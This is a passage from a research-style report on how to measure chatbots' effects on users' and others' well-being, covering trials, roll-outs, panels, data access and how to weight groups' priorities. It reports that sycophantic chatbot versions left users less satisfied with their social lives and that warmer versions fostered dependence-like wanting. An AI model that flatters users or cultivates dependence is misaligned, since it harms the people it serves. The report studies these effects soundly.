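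The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. They also reported more social support (by 0.10) and more frequent meetings in person (by 0.18), but no significant change in their emotional state or the time they spent working. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a further survey.

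This is the most relevant trial for the proposed dashboard because it measured everyday use of a general assistant, but the estimate is rough. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. The result for loneliness is compatible with anything from about 0.01 to 0.19, and trials of this size tend to overestimate the effects they detect. A quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and all had been willing to do so for $40 a week, which probably excludes the people who depend on it most. Repeating the trial with 1,570 people per group who finish it would resolve much of this uncertainty at a moderate cost.

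The trial also shows that the result depends on the indicator. A dashboard that measured loneliness would have recorded an improvement, but one that measured only mood would not have. Similarly, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that in a trial of Flourish, an AI well-being app for students, the app helped students feel calm and otherwise positive but had no significant effect on negative feelings such as anxiety.

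### Comparing one chatbot with another

Other trials have compared versions of a chatbot. These trials are less useful for finding out whether chatbots are good for people, but more useful to a developer deciding what to change.

The best-known experiment comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

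Across all conditions, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. But every group used a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people using either voice were a little less lonely than those using text, with regression coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03 on a loneliness score that runs from 1 to 4. People talked for longer to the voices (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so adjusting for time removes part of the voices' effect and can introduce new differences between the groups, which means the comparisons are no longer purely random. The Flourish trial avoided this problem by comparing participants by assigned group, however much they used the app.

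The finding that heavy users were lonelier and socialised less got more attention, but nobody assigned people to heavy use. Heavy users may have talked to ChatGPT more because they were already lonely. The withdrawal trial gives some reason to suspect this, since people who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping, although those who had used ChatGPT for more months or years did.

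A British trial gives firmer evidence that one feature made little difference. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of the open model Llama 3.1 to increase or reduce its relationship-seeking behaviour towards users. They assigned each of 2,028 adults to one of five settings for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. Compared with the versions that showed less of this behaviour, those that showed more changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a large effect unlikely, at least over a month.

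The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Measuring outcomes alone would not have revealed this. It may be an early sign of dependence or it may lead to nothing, and only a longer trial could show which.

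ImpactBench already tests for flattery, and there is evidence that flattery affects people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal problems with versions of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a fourth group had no assigned chatbot. Participants with the agreeable version ended up less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), though both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The effect in ordinary use is probably smaller, because the researchers chose topics in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship.

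A before-and-after comparison can also make a feature seem to cause changes that any chatbot would have produced. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from either a personalised model or an ordinary one on five consecutive days. Participants' views of the model's competence and usefulness changed over that time, as did how close they felt to it, but these changes came mostly from repeated use and little from personalisation.

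The length of a trial can also change its result. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people felt less lonely right after a session with a companion chatbot than before it, though the difference tended to shrink over the week. This is compatible with the withdrawal trial, in which people became less lonely without AI. A conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening, while regular conversations may leave less time for friends. A dashboard that surveyed users right after they closed the app would therefore show less loneliness than one that surveyed them on a random day.

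### Effects on people outside the trial

All these trials compare individuals who live in the same society, which is a serious limitation for a dashboard meant to cover everyone affected.

Suppose the spread of AI lowers everyone's income security by 0.2 standard deviations because employers need fewer staff, while using AI raises a person's own income security by 0.1. A trial would correctly show that users do 0.1 better than people who stop. But compared with a world without AI, users are 0.1 worse off and non-users 0.2 worse off. The trial misses the larger effect because both groups compete for the same jobs.

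Social effects may work the same way. When one person gives up chatbots for two weeks, their friends carry on as before. If a whole town gave them up, people might ask one another for help more often, or get tired of being asked. Zhao and colleagues surveyed only the participants, so their trial doesn't show how participants' relatives and coworkers felt about the additional questions. Allcott and colleagues warn that the effects of leaving Facebook could also differ if many people left at once.

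One remedy is to randomise whole groups, such as schools, offices or towns, and survey everyone in them. A company could introduce an assistant in half of its offices, chosen at random, and compare all employees, including those who never open it. This takes more people, because colleagues in one office resemble each other and so each adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people per office and ρ measures how similar they are. With 100 people per office and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 2.98. To detect an average effect of 0.1 across all staff, each side then needs about 4,700 people in 47 offices, instead of 1,570 people randomised individually. If the assistant affects only a tenth of the staff by that amount, the average effect falls to 0.01, which a sample of this size is too small to detect reliably.

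Even this design covers only effects within the group, so it leaves out a translator who loses work because a client's office started using the assistant. To include such people, the researchers would have to decide in advance whom the system might affect and survey them separately, as IEEE 7010 recommends at the planning stage.

### Roll-outs, regions and panels

When a trial isn't possible, a staggered roll-out is often the best alternative. Facebook reached American colleges in stages in 2004 and 2005. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who used this sequence to estimate that the platform worsened students' mental health. Because whole colleges joined, the method can detect effects on students who never opened an account, which the withdrawal experiments could not.

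Suppose the share of lonely people rises from 20% to 24% in the regions that get a chatbot first, and from 21% to 23% in those that get it later. The increase is 4 percentage points in the first regions and 2 in the others, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is 2 points. This assumes that loneliness would have risen equally in both without the chatbot. Data from earlier years can make the assumption more or less plausible, but cannot prove it. Companies usually launch first where they expect the most demand or the fewest legal obstacles, and loneliness may already be changing at a different rate in those places. A developer could avoid this problem by choosing the order of regions at random, which would take little extra effort if it was going to release the product in stages anyway.

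The method stops working when the last region gets the product, because no region without it remains for comparison. A chatbot can reach every region within weeks, and people in a region still waiting for it can use a rival's chatbot. Harms that take years to develop will therefore rarely show up in a roll-out study.

With only two regions, as in the comparison that Havrda and Rakova suggest, any local event can be mistaken for an effect of AI, so a monitoring programme should cover many regions. Policy decisions occasionally create a useful comparison by accident. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the country's data protection authority intervened. A programme that was already collecting weekly data in Italy and its neighbours could have used the interruption as a comparison, although some Italians got around the block. This is a reason to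 measure continuously rather than wait until someone suspects an effect.

Panels, which survey the same people repeatedly, can run for much longer than most trials. They show whether people's well-being changes after they start or stop using a product, and comparing each person with their earlier answers removes fixed differences such as personality. But an event such as a divorce may change both a person's use of AI and their well-being. People also drop out of panels. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and only 439 of them (37%) answered again about a year later. The study found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with people. Its statistical correction for the missing 63% depends on assumptions about why they left. If the people doing worst stopped answering,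 the panel would make the service look better than it was.

### What developers would have to share

Independent researchers can run a withdrawal trial without a developer's help, as Zhao and colleagues did with volunteers and a browser extension, but without that help they can't randomise a roll-out, find a representative sample of users or learn when a model changed.

At a minimum, a monitor needs to know how many people use the product, in which places and age groups, and for how long. It also needs the dates of changes to the model and the app. Without them, it might not know that a jump in loneliness in March followed the introduction of a new memory feature in February. Developers routinely run A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions. If a monitor could add a few well-being questions to these tests, it would get randomised evidence from groups far larger than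 1,570 at little extra cost. Developers should have to register such tests beforehand, because otherwise they could publish only the favourable ones.

Usage logs matter because people's own reports can be unreliable. In the follow-up to the withdrawal trial, the fourteen-day group reported using AI much less than the comparison group, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' recorded use did not differ significantly. Participants have to consent to having their logs linked to survey answers, since conversations can reveal illness or an affair. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report to the MIT and OpenAI trial, describes getting explicit consent to analyze individual data. A monitor can often use just the number, length and general subject of conversations, without their text.

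Such cooperation is uncommon. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) attributes the scarcity of studies on companion app users partly to the difficulty of getting data from the companies. The Facebook and Instagram experiment is an example of a good agreement. Meta, which owns both platforms, placed invitations at the top of millions of users' feeds, deactivated the accounts and supplied data on use. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Still, fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment, so even full cooperation doesn't produce a representative sample. Meta also agreed to take part, whereas a standing monitor would need the same terms from companies that would rather not.

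European law now partly provides for this. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, and detailed rules for these requests have applied since 29 October 2025. The research must help identify or understand systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to mental well-being, or help assess what the company does about them. Researchers apply to a national regulator, normally the one in the country where the company has its European base. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't hold the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

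The rules list users' engagement histories and A/B test results as examples of data that researchers may request, and both would be valuable here. But the rules cover only chatbots that fall under the Act's duty to assess risks, and only data that a company already holds. A researcher cannot use them to make a developer run a new trial, randomise its next roll-out or ask its users about loneliness. Article 40 separately gives researchers access to publicly visible data, which helps with studying social media but hardly at all with private conversations. To study those, it may be best to ask users to download their own records and donate them.

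### Slow and diffuse harms

One could object that the harms most worth monitoring are the ones that none of these methods can attribute. A generation might gradually lose the ability to write or to put up with difficult friends. If this takes ten years and happens to everyone, a six-week trial is too short, and there is no unaffected region to compare. A withdrawal trial wouldn't reveal the harm either, because taking the product away doesn't undo it. Someone who has forgotten how to draft a contract won't remember after two weeks without a chatbot, so the trial would correctly show that the chatbot now helps them.

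The existing evidence supports part of this objection. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, a measure of psychological distress worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The effect of leaving Instagram in that age group was about 17% as large, but Allcott and colleagues caution that this figure does not measure Instagram's share of the decline. The trial tested five additional weeks without Instagram for one person at a time, whereas a whole generation adopted it over fifteen years. In the ChatGPT trial, effects on people's sense of competence and autonomy appeared only at the follow-up two weeks after the trial ended, so some effects do take longer to appear than a trial lasts.

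A reasonable approach is to use the monitor to track the affected groups for years and, when something changes, run a trial to find out whether the product caused it. For example, if loneliness rose among heavy users soon after a chatbot gained a long-term memory, the developer could switch the memory off for a random 1,570 consenting users and compare them with another 1,570. There will be false alarms, but each leads only to an unnecessary trial. A monitor that tests four dimensions in three groups every quarter makes 48 comparisons a year, and at the 5% level two or three of them will look like real changes even if nothing has happened.

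Slow harms are also easier to attribute to an AI system if preparations start early. A developer could withhold a new feature from a small random group of users for several years and survey them alongside everyone else. Schools could adopt AI tutors in a random order over three or four years and test what pupils can do unaided. Both experiments have to begin before the product is widely used. Zhao and colleagues note that experiments with new users are already becoming harder because fewer people are left who don't use AI.

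That still leaves harms that are slow, small for each person and spread over everybody at once, such as a change in what people expect of their friends. A monitor may detect them in the national figures without ever being able to attribute them to a product. Researchers can establish a cause without a trial, as they did for smoking and lung cancer, mainly by following smokers and non-smokers for decades. But smokers were many times more likely to get the disease, a difference too large for self-selection to explain. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations could easily come from the kind of people who choose to use a chatbot.

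## How can affected people be asked what matters most, and how far can their answers be trusted?

A trial may show that a chatbot gives people more free time and weakens their skills, but not which matters more to them. Researchers have several methods for finding out, but these often produce different weights, partly because only some methods make people give up one thing to get another.

### The main methods

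The sample questions below use the four dimensions of the invented chatbot dashboard.

| Method | Sample question | Does the person face a trade-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance rating | How important is free time to you, from 0 to 10? | No, everything can get a 10 |
| Fixed budget | How would you divide 100 points among free time, skills, social connection and income security? | Yes |
| Choice between options | Would you rather have slightly more free time or slightly better skills, if nothing else changed? | Yes |
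| Rating of described lives | How satisfied would you be with a life with plenty of free time, few friends and a secure income? | Only across several answers |
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with your life as a whole? | No |

People can rate the importance of each dimension in a few seconds, and the researcher can turn the ratings into weights by dividing each one by the person's total, as the OECD does for the Better Life Index. But a person who rates everything 10 gets equal weights without having compared the dimensions. Asking people to rank the dimensions shows their order but not how much more one matters than another. Decancq and Lugo (2008), in *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation*, describe a study in the Maldives that used a formula to turn ranks into weights. With four dimensions, the formula gives 40% to the first, 30% to the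 second, 20% to the third and 10% to the last, even if the person cares about little besides the first.

People dividing a fixed budget have to choose, because giving more to one dimension leaves less for the others. In *The regional heterogeneity of wellbeing “expenditure” preferences*, Becchetti, Corrado and Fiaschetti used Italian newspaper websites to ask people how they would divide a virtual government budget among the domains of Italy's official well-being framework. Health received the most, followed by education and training, and then work and life balance. Becchetti and colleagues argue that people had little reason to answer strategically, since their own money was not at stake. However, the answers also depend on what people think public spending can achieve. Someone may care most about friendship but give it nothing because they don't think government spending can improve it.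 Asking people to divide abstract points instead avoids this problem, but they may not know what a point stands for.

Choices between options come closest to what the weights in an index do. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, first asked Americans to rate aspects of their lives, such as physical health, from 0 to 100. Participants then chose between small changes from those levels, for example a rise of 4 points in one aspect or 5 points in another, with everything else staying the same. A statistical model estimated the weights that best explained the choices, assuming that, apart from occasional errors, people prefer a change in A to a change in B when

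weight of A × change in A > weight of B × change in B

Someone who can't decide between 2 points of health and 6 points of free time values a point of health three times as much as a point of free time. The main estimates come from 574,282 choices by 896 people, or about 640 each, covering 126 aspects of life. A dashboard with four dimensions has six pairs to compare, so a much shorter questionnaire would be enough.

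Answers also depend on whether people are asked to choose for themselves or as voters. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) reports an earlier survey of about 4,600 Americans, in which some questions were about personal decisions and others were about national policies on which everyone would vote. People gave high weights to happiness, health, family and security in both cases, and also to political rights and compassion for the poor when they answered as voters. Asking users only about their own lives would miss any concern they have for the translators whose work the chatbot takes.

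Researchers can also ask people to rate whole lives. In *Well-BOA*, Van Loon and Decancq (2024) asked 813 people aged 50 or over in Flanders, Belgium, to each rate seven invented lives from 0 to 10. The lives varied randomly in health, social relations, income, leisure, useful activity and religion, so the researchers could estimate how much each of these added to the rating. They also corrected for some people giving higher ratings overall. Health, social relations and income mattered most, and religion hardly at all. Going from moderately severe to non-severe health problems added more to the rating than going from non-severe problems to none. An index with one fixed weight for health can reflect this difference only if its health scale accounts for it.

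The last method doesn't ask people what they value. Researchers measure each dimension of people's lives, ask how satisfied they are overall, and fit an equation of the form

life satisfaction = a × health + b × income + c × friendship + … + other influences

The weights are the coefficients a, b and c, scaled to sum to 1. This spares people difficult comparisons, but the results can be odd. *What if we voted on the weights of a multidimensional well-being index?* (Decancq, Van Ootegem and Verhofstadt, 2011) applied the method to a survey of 1,552 people in Flanders. Respondents rated health the most important of nine dimensions, yet the equation gave it a weight of only 7%. When the equation also accounted for age, sex, nationality and personality, health got no weight because its effect was no longer clearly positive. Education got no weight in either version. The method finds what distinguishes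 satisfied people from dissatisfied ones, which may not be what people care about most.

### Ratings understate the differences

Benjamin and colleagues could compare ratings with choices because many of their participants also rated how important the aspects were. The average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the weights from the choices (on a logarithmic scale), so ratings are a fairly good guide to the order of importance. But they understate how much more some aspects matter than others. When people rated one aspect a standard deviation above another, its weight in the choices was typically about 4.4 times as large. Parents in the study valued a point of their children's health 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect, a ratio too large to express with whole-number ratings from 0 to 10.

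This compression can change whether a product appears to help or harm someone. Suppose an office worker rates free time 8 and each of the other three dimensions 6, but would give up two points on any of the others to gain one point of free time. The ratings give free time a weight of 31% and each of the others 23%, while the choices give 40% and 20%. With the changes in the invented example, the worker's index falls by 0.004 using the rating weights but rises by 0.010 using the choice weights.

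Better wording may solve part of the problem. When Benjamin and colleagues asked how much of other things people would give up to get more of an aspect, the correlation rose from 0.84 to 0.93, although the increase may be due to chance. Questions should also state the size of the change. "How important is friendship?" doesn't specify one, but building an index requires knowing how much people value a particular change, such as a move from 0.64 to 0.70 on its scale. A monitor could describe that move in concrete terms, such as one more evening a month with friends, and ask people to compare it with an extra hour of free time a week.

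None of these methods removes the temptation to give a respectable answer. Earning more than the people around you ranked near the bottom in the choices, and people also said others would be embarrassed to want it. Benjamin and colleagues found that such embarrassment explained 15% of the differences between the weights, and that adjusting for it changed the order little. In surveys about AI, people might similarly understate how much they like convenience and overstate how much they care about keeping up their skills. Benjamin and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the assumption that hypothetical choices reveal true preferences without bias "is surely wrong", but they thought relying on it was better than relying on experts' opinions of what people should value. That seems right for AI too, where many of the experts work for developers.

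### What users of the Better Life Index chose

The largest collection of importance ratings comes from the OECD's Better Life Index website. Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto (2018), in *What matters the most to people?*, analysed about 130,000 responses that users shared between May 2011 and December 2017, when the site rated importance on a scale from 0 to 5. In OECD countries, health ranked first, followed in order by life satisfaction, education, work-life balance, safety, the environment, housing, jobs, income, community and civic engagement.

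Men gave more weight to income than women did, while women gave more to community and work-life balance. Older users gave more weight to health, safety, housing and civic engagement, while users under 35 gave more to life satisfaction, work-life balance, jobs, income and community. Users in South America gave particular weight to education, jobs and civic engagement, and those in Asia-Pacific to safety and work-life balance. Health came first in Europe and life satisfaction in North America.

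These differences were small. If a user rated all 11 dimensions equally, each would get 9.1% of the weight. Among the 27,242 responses from 2014 that Balestra and colleagues examined more closely, men gave income 0.64 percentage points more weight than women did. Users aged 55 or over gave work-life balance 1.24 points less weight than users under 25 did. Sex, age, region and living conditions in the user's country together explained only 1% to 2% of the differences in the weights.

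The figures describe people who chose to visit the website and share their answers, and are a poor guide to the general public. Only 41% of respondents were women and only 3% were 65 or over, while more than half were under 35. Respondents were probably also better educated than average, but most did not report their education. The website could not identify individual users, so some may have answered more than once. Giving women's answers more weight to make up for their low number might make the sample less representative. For example, if women in a country are better educated than men, the extra weight would give well-educated people still more influence.

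Users may also have misunderstood the task. They rated one dimension at a time, and Balestra and colleagues warn that users may not have realised the website treated the ratings as relative. Someone who raised health from 3 to 5 automatically reduced the weight of every other dimension.

About 4,100 users also said how satisfied they were with each part of their own lives. For nine of the 11 dimensions, people who were more satisfied with a dimension gave it more weight. They may have worked harder for what they valued, or come to value what they had. In the second case, a person whose skills declined might start to care less about skills, and the weights would hide part of the loss. But in the choices that Benjamin and colleagues studied, for many aspects, people who were doing badly gave more weight to an improvement. The two results are compatible because a rating measures how much something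 matters in general, while a choice measures the value of a little more of it, which is what an index that tracks changes needs.

### The Flemish vote

Using the same Flemish survey, Decancq and colleagues tested how well nine sets of weights matched people's own priorities. They inferred votes from the importance ratings rather than holding an actual vote. The nine dimensions form 36 pairs, such as health and education. If a person rated health above education and a set of weights did the same, the pair counted as agreement. A set's support was the average share of pairs on which people agreed with it.

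| How the researchers set the weights | Support |
|---|---|
| From how people judged their opportunities in life (two versions) | 40% and 38% |
| From life satisfaction (two versions) | 38% and 35% |
| More weight where fewer people do badly | 38% |
| From a statistical summary of the differences between people | 34% |
| Equal weights for health, education and living standards only | 32% |
| Whatever makes the average person look best off | 31% |
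| Equal weights for all nine dimensions | 24% |

Equal weights did worst, and Decancq and colleagues conclude that their data don't justify using them, but much of this result comes from the voting rule. Equal weights make every pair of dimensions a tie, so they agree with a person on a pair only if that person rated both dimensions the same, which happened in 24% of cases. A ranking drawn at random would agree with the person in half of the other 76%, for support of about 38%. The best of the nine sets got only 40%. If the rule gave half a point whenever only one side had a tie, equal weights would score 62% and the best set about 52%.

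The vote is therefore weak evidence against equal weights, but it does show that statistical methods are a poor substitute for asking people. None of the nine sets used the importance ratings, and hardly any matched them better than chance. Experts may not be a good substitute either. Decancq and Lugo cite a survey in which development researchers rated the three parts of the Human Development Index, and their average weights were statistically indistinguishable from equal ones. The survey doesn't show whether people in the countries they study would choose the same weights.

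The choice of weights also affects who is identified as badly off. Decancq and colleagues counted people as badly off if their index was below 60% of the median. 13.7% of the population met this definition under at least one of nine sets of weights, but only 1.2% met it under all nine. A regulator looking for the people an AI system had left worst off could also identify different people depending on the weights.

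### Why matching age and sex is not enough

Survey companies often set quotas so that a sample matches the population in age, sex and region. This helps only if people of the same age, sex and region also have similar priorities, which the OECD's results give little reason to expect. Benjamin and colleagues likewise found that preferences differed greatly within demographic groups but not between them. A sample can therefore have the right number of women over 60 and still consist mainly of people who enjoy surveys and have unusual priorities.

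Becchetti and colleagues found larger differences between groups. Political orientation, age, education and gender strongly affected how people divided the Italian budget. The differences may be larger because dividing public money brings in views about what the state should do. Even so, the finding suggests that a sample for an AI monitor should also match the population in education and politics, and probably in how much people use AI.

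### Reaching people who don't use the system

The best way to include non-users would be to draw a random sample from the whole population and ask people about their work, household and use of AI. The sample would then include current users, former users and people who had never used AI, in roughly the right proportions if most of those invited took part. It would also include people who don't know that a system affects them, such as job applicants whom a program rejected before anyone read their letters.

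Small groups need their own samples. If one adult in a thousand is a translator, a random sample of 5,000 adults will contain about five. A monitor could draw another 500 translators from the membership lists of professional associations and count each translator's answers a hundredth as much as other people's in any average for the whole population. The lists should date from before the chatbot's release, because the translators who lost the most work may since have left the profession. For families, the monitor could survey everyone in randomly chosen households, because users who pick a relative to answer may pick one who shares their opinion. These sampling methods don't settle how much influence each group should have on a common set of weights.

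### Effects that people haven't noticed

People can judge how much an effect matters without having noticed it. A user may not know that a chatbot has made them lonelier, but can still say how much loneliness matters compared with free time. The monitor can measure loneliness and run a trial to test whether the chatbot caused it, so the user only has to supply the weight. Asking "How much has the chatbot improved your life?" would be a mistake, because the answer mixes what changed, what caused it and how much it matters.

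Benjamin and colleagues suggest that stated preferences may become less reliable as the options move further from a person's present life. An office worker can easily imagine having an extra free hour, but may find it harder to imagine needing help to write a letter of complaint. Concrete descriptions should make unfamiliar situations easier to imagine. Van Loon and Decancq, for example, described social relations by how often a person saw family or friends rather than by a score. A monitor could describe a loss of skill by listing the tasks a person could no longer do alone.

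Researchers could also ask people who have experienced life both with and without AI assistants. In a withdrawal trial like the one by Zhao and colleagues, they could ask participants to choose between free time and social connection before and after two weeks without the assistants. If participants gave social connection more weight afterwards, their first answers may have reflected a lack of experience. Two weeks is too short to learn what losing a skill over ten years is like, so weights for slow harms will remain partly guesswork.

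People also can't give weight to a dimension that is missing from the questionnaire. The 126 aspects in the American study came from more than 2,000 candidates, but that work began before most people had used a chatbot. Open questions, such as "What has changed in your life since you or your colleagues started using AI?", could reveal gaps before the monitor's dimensions are final.

### Public input on AI so far

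AI developers have asked the public for advice, but mostly about how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written for its own model, and the public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

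In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to judge possible answers to sensitive questions. Their views largely agreed with the company's written rules for its models, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where the two differed.

These exercises show that ordinary people can give usable answers to detailed questions about AI. They don't provide weights for a dashboard, because participants were asked what a chatbot should do, not how much more loneliness they would accept for an extra free evening. People may agree that a chatbot should be honest and still disagree about that trade-off. The companies also chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

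### Survey answers written by AI

Online surveys are the cheapest way to collect weights, but an AI program can now fill them in. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that passed 99.8% of data quality checks in 6,000 trials. The checks included logic puzzles, instructions to follow, and questions that a chatbot can answer but most people can't. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys Scientists* quotes the conclusion that researchers can no longer trust that survey responses come from real people.

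Such programs could be a serious threat without yet being common. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study of around 4,800 responses from 12 companies, which found that fewer than 1% contained text that an AI had probably written. At a thirteenth company, the study flagged about 16% of 400 responses. The choice of survey company can therefore matter a great deal.

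The study used a detection tool from Prolific, a survey company that also paid for the research. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* describes a test in which the tool correctly distinguished 125 people from five AI agents that each completed the survey 25 times. This is encouraging, but the account comes from an interested party. Even with no errors in 125 attempts, the true rate at which the tool misses AI agents could be as high as about 2.4%. The result also applies only to those five agents, and someone who wanted to influence a monitor could keep adjusting an agent until the tool failed to detect it.

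Online surveys had a fraud problem before chatbots existed. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman traced many apparent bots to people abroad who answered surveys for money, sometimes with little English. Some people bought and sold survey workers' identification numbers. A test that respondents are human would not exclude these people, so a monitor also has to check that respondents belong to the target population.

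Enough false answers could turn the invented chatbot's index from a fall into a rise. Suppose that real people give free time an average weight of 25%, and false respondents give it 100%. If 1% of the answers are false, the average rises only to 25.75%. If about 11% are false, it reaches one third, the turning point for the index, and if 16% are false, it reaches 37%. Developers have an obvious interest in such a shift, but the false answers could equally come from people who only want the payment.

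In surveys about AI, the heaviest users of chatbots may also be the most likely to let one answer for them, so the dashboard could miss the real views of the people whose lives have changed most. Tools that detect AI-written text would not help much, because someone choosing between two options writes nothing.

### Random selection and citizens' panels

Random selection prevents the easiest kind of fraud, in which one person submits many AI-generated responses. A public body can draw names from a population register, or addresses where no register exists, and send each person a letter with a single-use code. Someone would then need a thousand letters to submit a thousand responses. This also prevents the double counting that may have affected the OECD's data, and makes it harder for enthusiasts to dominate the survey. But people who receive a letter can still have a chatbot fill in the form,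 or ignore the letter. If only one in five replies, the sample is again self-selected, so the monitor should follow up a smaller sample of those who didn't reply, in person if necessary.

Interviews at home make it much harder for an AI to answer, but they are expensive. One compromise is to interview a random subset of people and compare their weights with those from the online forms. If the online group gave free time ten more points, the monitor would know something was wrong, although people may also answer differently when an interviewer is listening.

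A citizens' panel brings randomly chosen people together to hear evidence and discuss it. In 2024, for example, Belgium convened 60 residents to discuss AI over three weekends. Organisers usually invite a large random sample and then draw the panel from those who accept, so that it resembles the population in age, sex and education. For an AI monitor, they should also match the panel to the population on whether people use AI and whether it has affected their work. Meeting in person rules out bots, and members have time to learn about effects they had not noticed.

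A panel of 60 people is too small to set precise weights. If people's weights for free time typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, the panel's average would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, compared with 0.6 for a sample of 1,000. The average for 12 displaced workers on the panel would have a margin of nearly 6 points. Decancq and Lugo also warn that powerful groups can put pressure on participatory exercises, and a developer could lobby 60 people more easily than an anonymous sample of thousands.

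It would make sense to start with the panel, which could decide which dimensions belong on the dashboard and test whether people understand the survey questions. A large random sample could then take the survey and make the choices that produce the weights. The panel could answer the same survey at the end of its discussions. If its answers differed from the sample's, the monitor would have to decide whether the panel knew more or had stopped being typical of the people it was meant to represent. Publishing both sets of answers would let readers see how much the difference mattered.

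## What happens to the weights when groups disagree?

A monitor that has asked people for their weights will usually find that different groups gave different answers. Suppose that in the invented example, users of the chatbot, workers whose tasks it takes over, and others (such as users' families) have these average weights:

| | Free time | Skills | Social connection | Income security | Change in index |
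|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score | +0.10 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.05 | |
| Users' weights (50% of people) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.025 |
| Workers' weights (20%) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.035 |
| Others' weights (30%) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.022 |
| Average over everyone | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | −0.001 |

The last column multiplies each change by its weight and adds the results. With users' weights, the index changes by 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.06 − 0.1 × 0.05 = +0.025. The index for the same year falls under everyone else's weights. If the three groups voted on whether things had improved, the vote would be tied.

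### Who counts

The average change across everyone is so close to zero that its sign depends on who answers the survey. If the monitor recruits people through the app, so that users are 80% of respondents and the other two groups 10% each, the index rises by 0.014 instead of falling by 0.001. The change turns positive once users exceed about 52% of respondents, assuming the other two groups keep their relative sizes. Even a random sample of 1,000 people would exceed that share by chance roughly one time in ten.

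Statisticians can correct for this by scaling each group's answers to its true share of the affected people, but someone has to decide who counts as affected. If the monitor counted only half of the 30% in the "others" group, perhaps because it included users' partners but not their friends, the index would rise by 0.003. The people running it should therefore settle this definition before they see the results.

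Weighting groups by population share also counts a user who saves ten minutes a day as much as a translator who loses their livelihood. Weighting the three groups equally would lower the index by 0.011, but the index would then depend even more on how the monitor divides people into groups. For example, splitting the workers into translators and illustrators would double their combined weight relative to each of the other groups.

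### What a weight means

A weight of 0.5 for free time means little until one knows the scales. Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*, interpret weights through the trade-offs they imply, meaning how much of one dimension a person could give up for a little more of another without changing the index. If the index adds up normalised scores, the trade-off rate is

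units of B worth one unit of A = (weight of A / weight of B) × (range of B / range of A)

where the range is the maximum of the scale minus the minimum, in ordinary units such as hours.

Suppose the monitor measures free time on a scale from 10 to 50 hours a week, and social connection on a scale from 0 to 20 meetings with friends or family a month. With users' weights, one more meeting a month is worth (0.2 / 0.5) × (40 / 20) = 0.8 hours of free time a week. If the monitor raises the top of the connection scale to 40 meetings, the same meeting is worth only 0.4 hours, even though users haven't changed their minds. The measured fall in social connection shrinks from 0.06 to 0.03, and the index with average weights goes from −0.001 to +0.007. Similarly, raising the minimum of the free-time scale from 10 to 30 hours would make each hour count twice as much.

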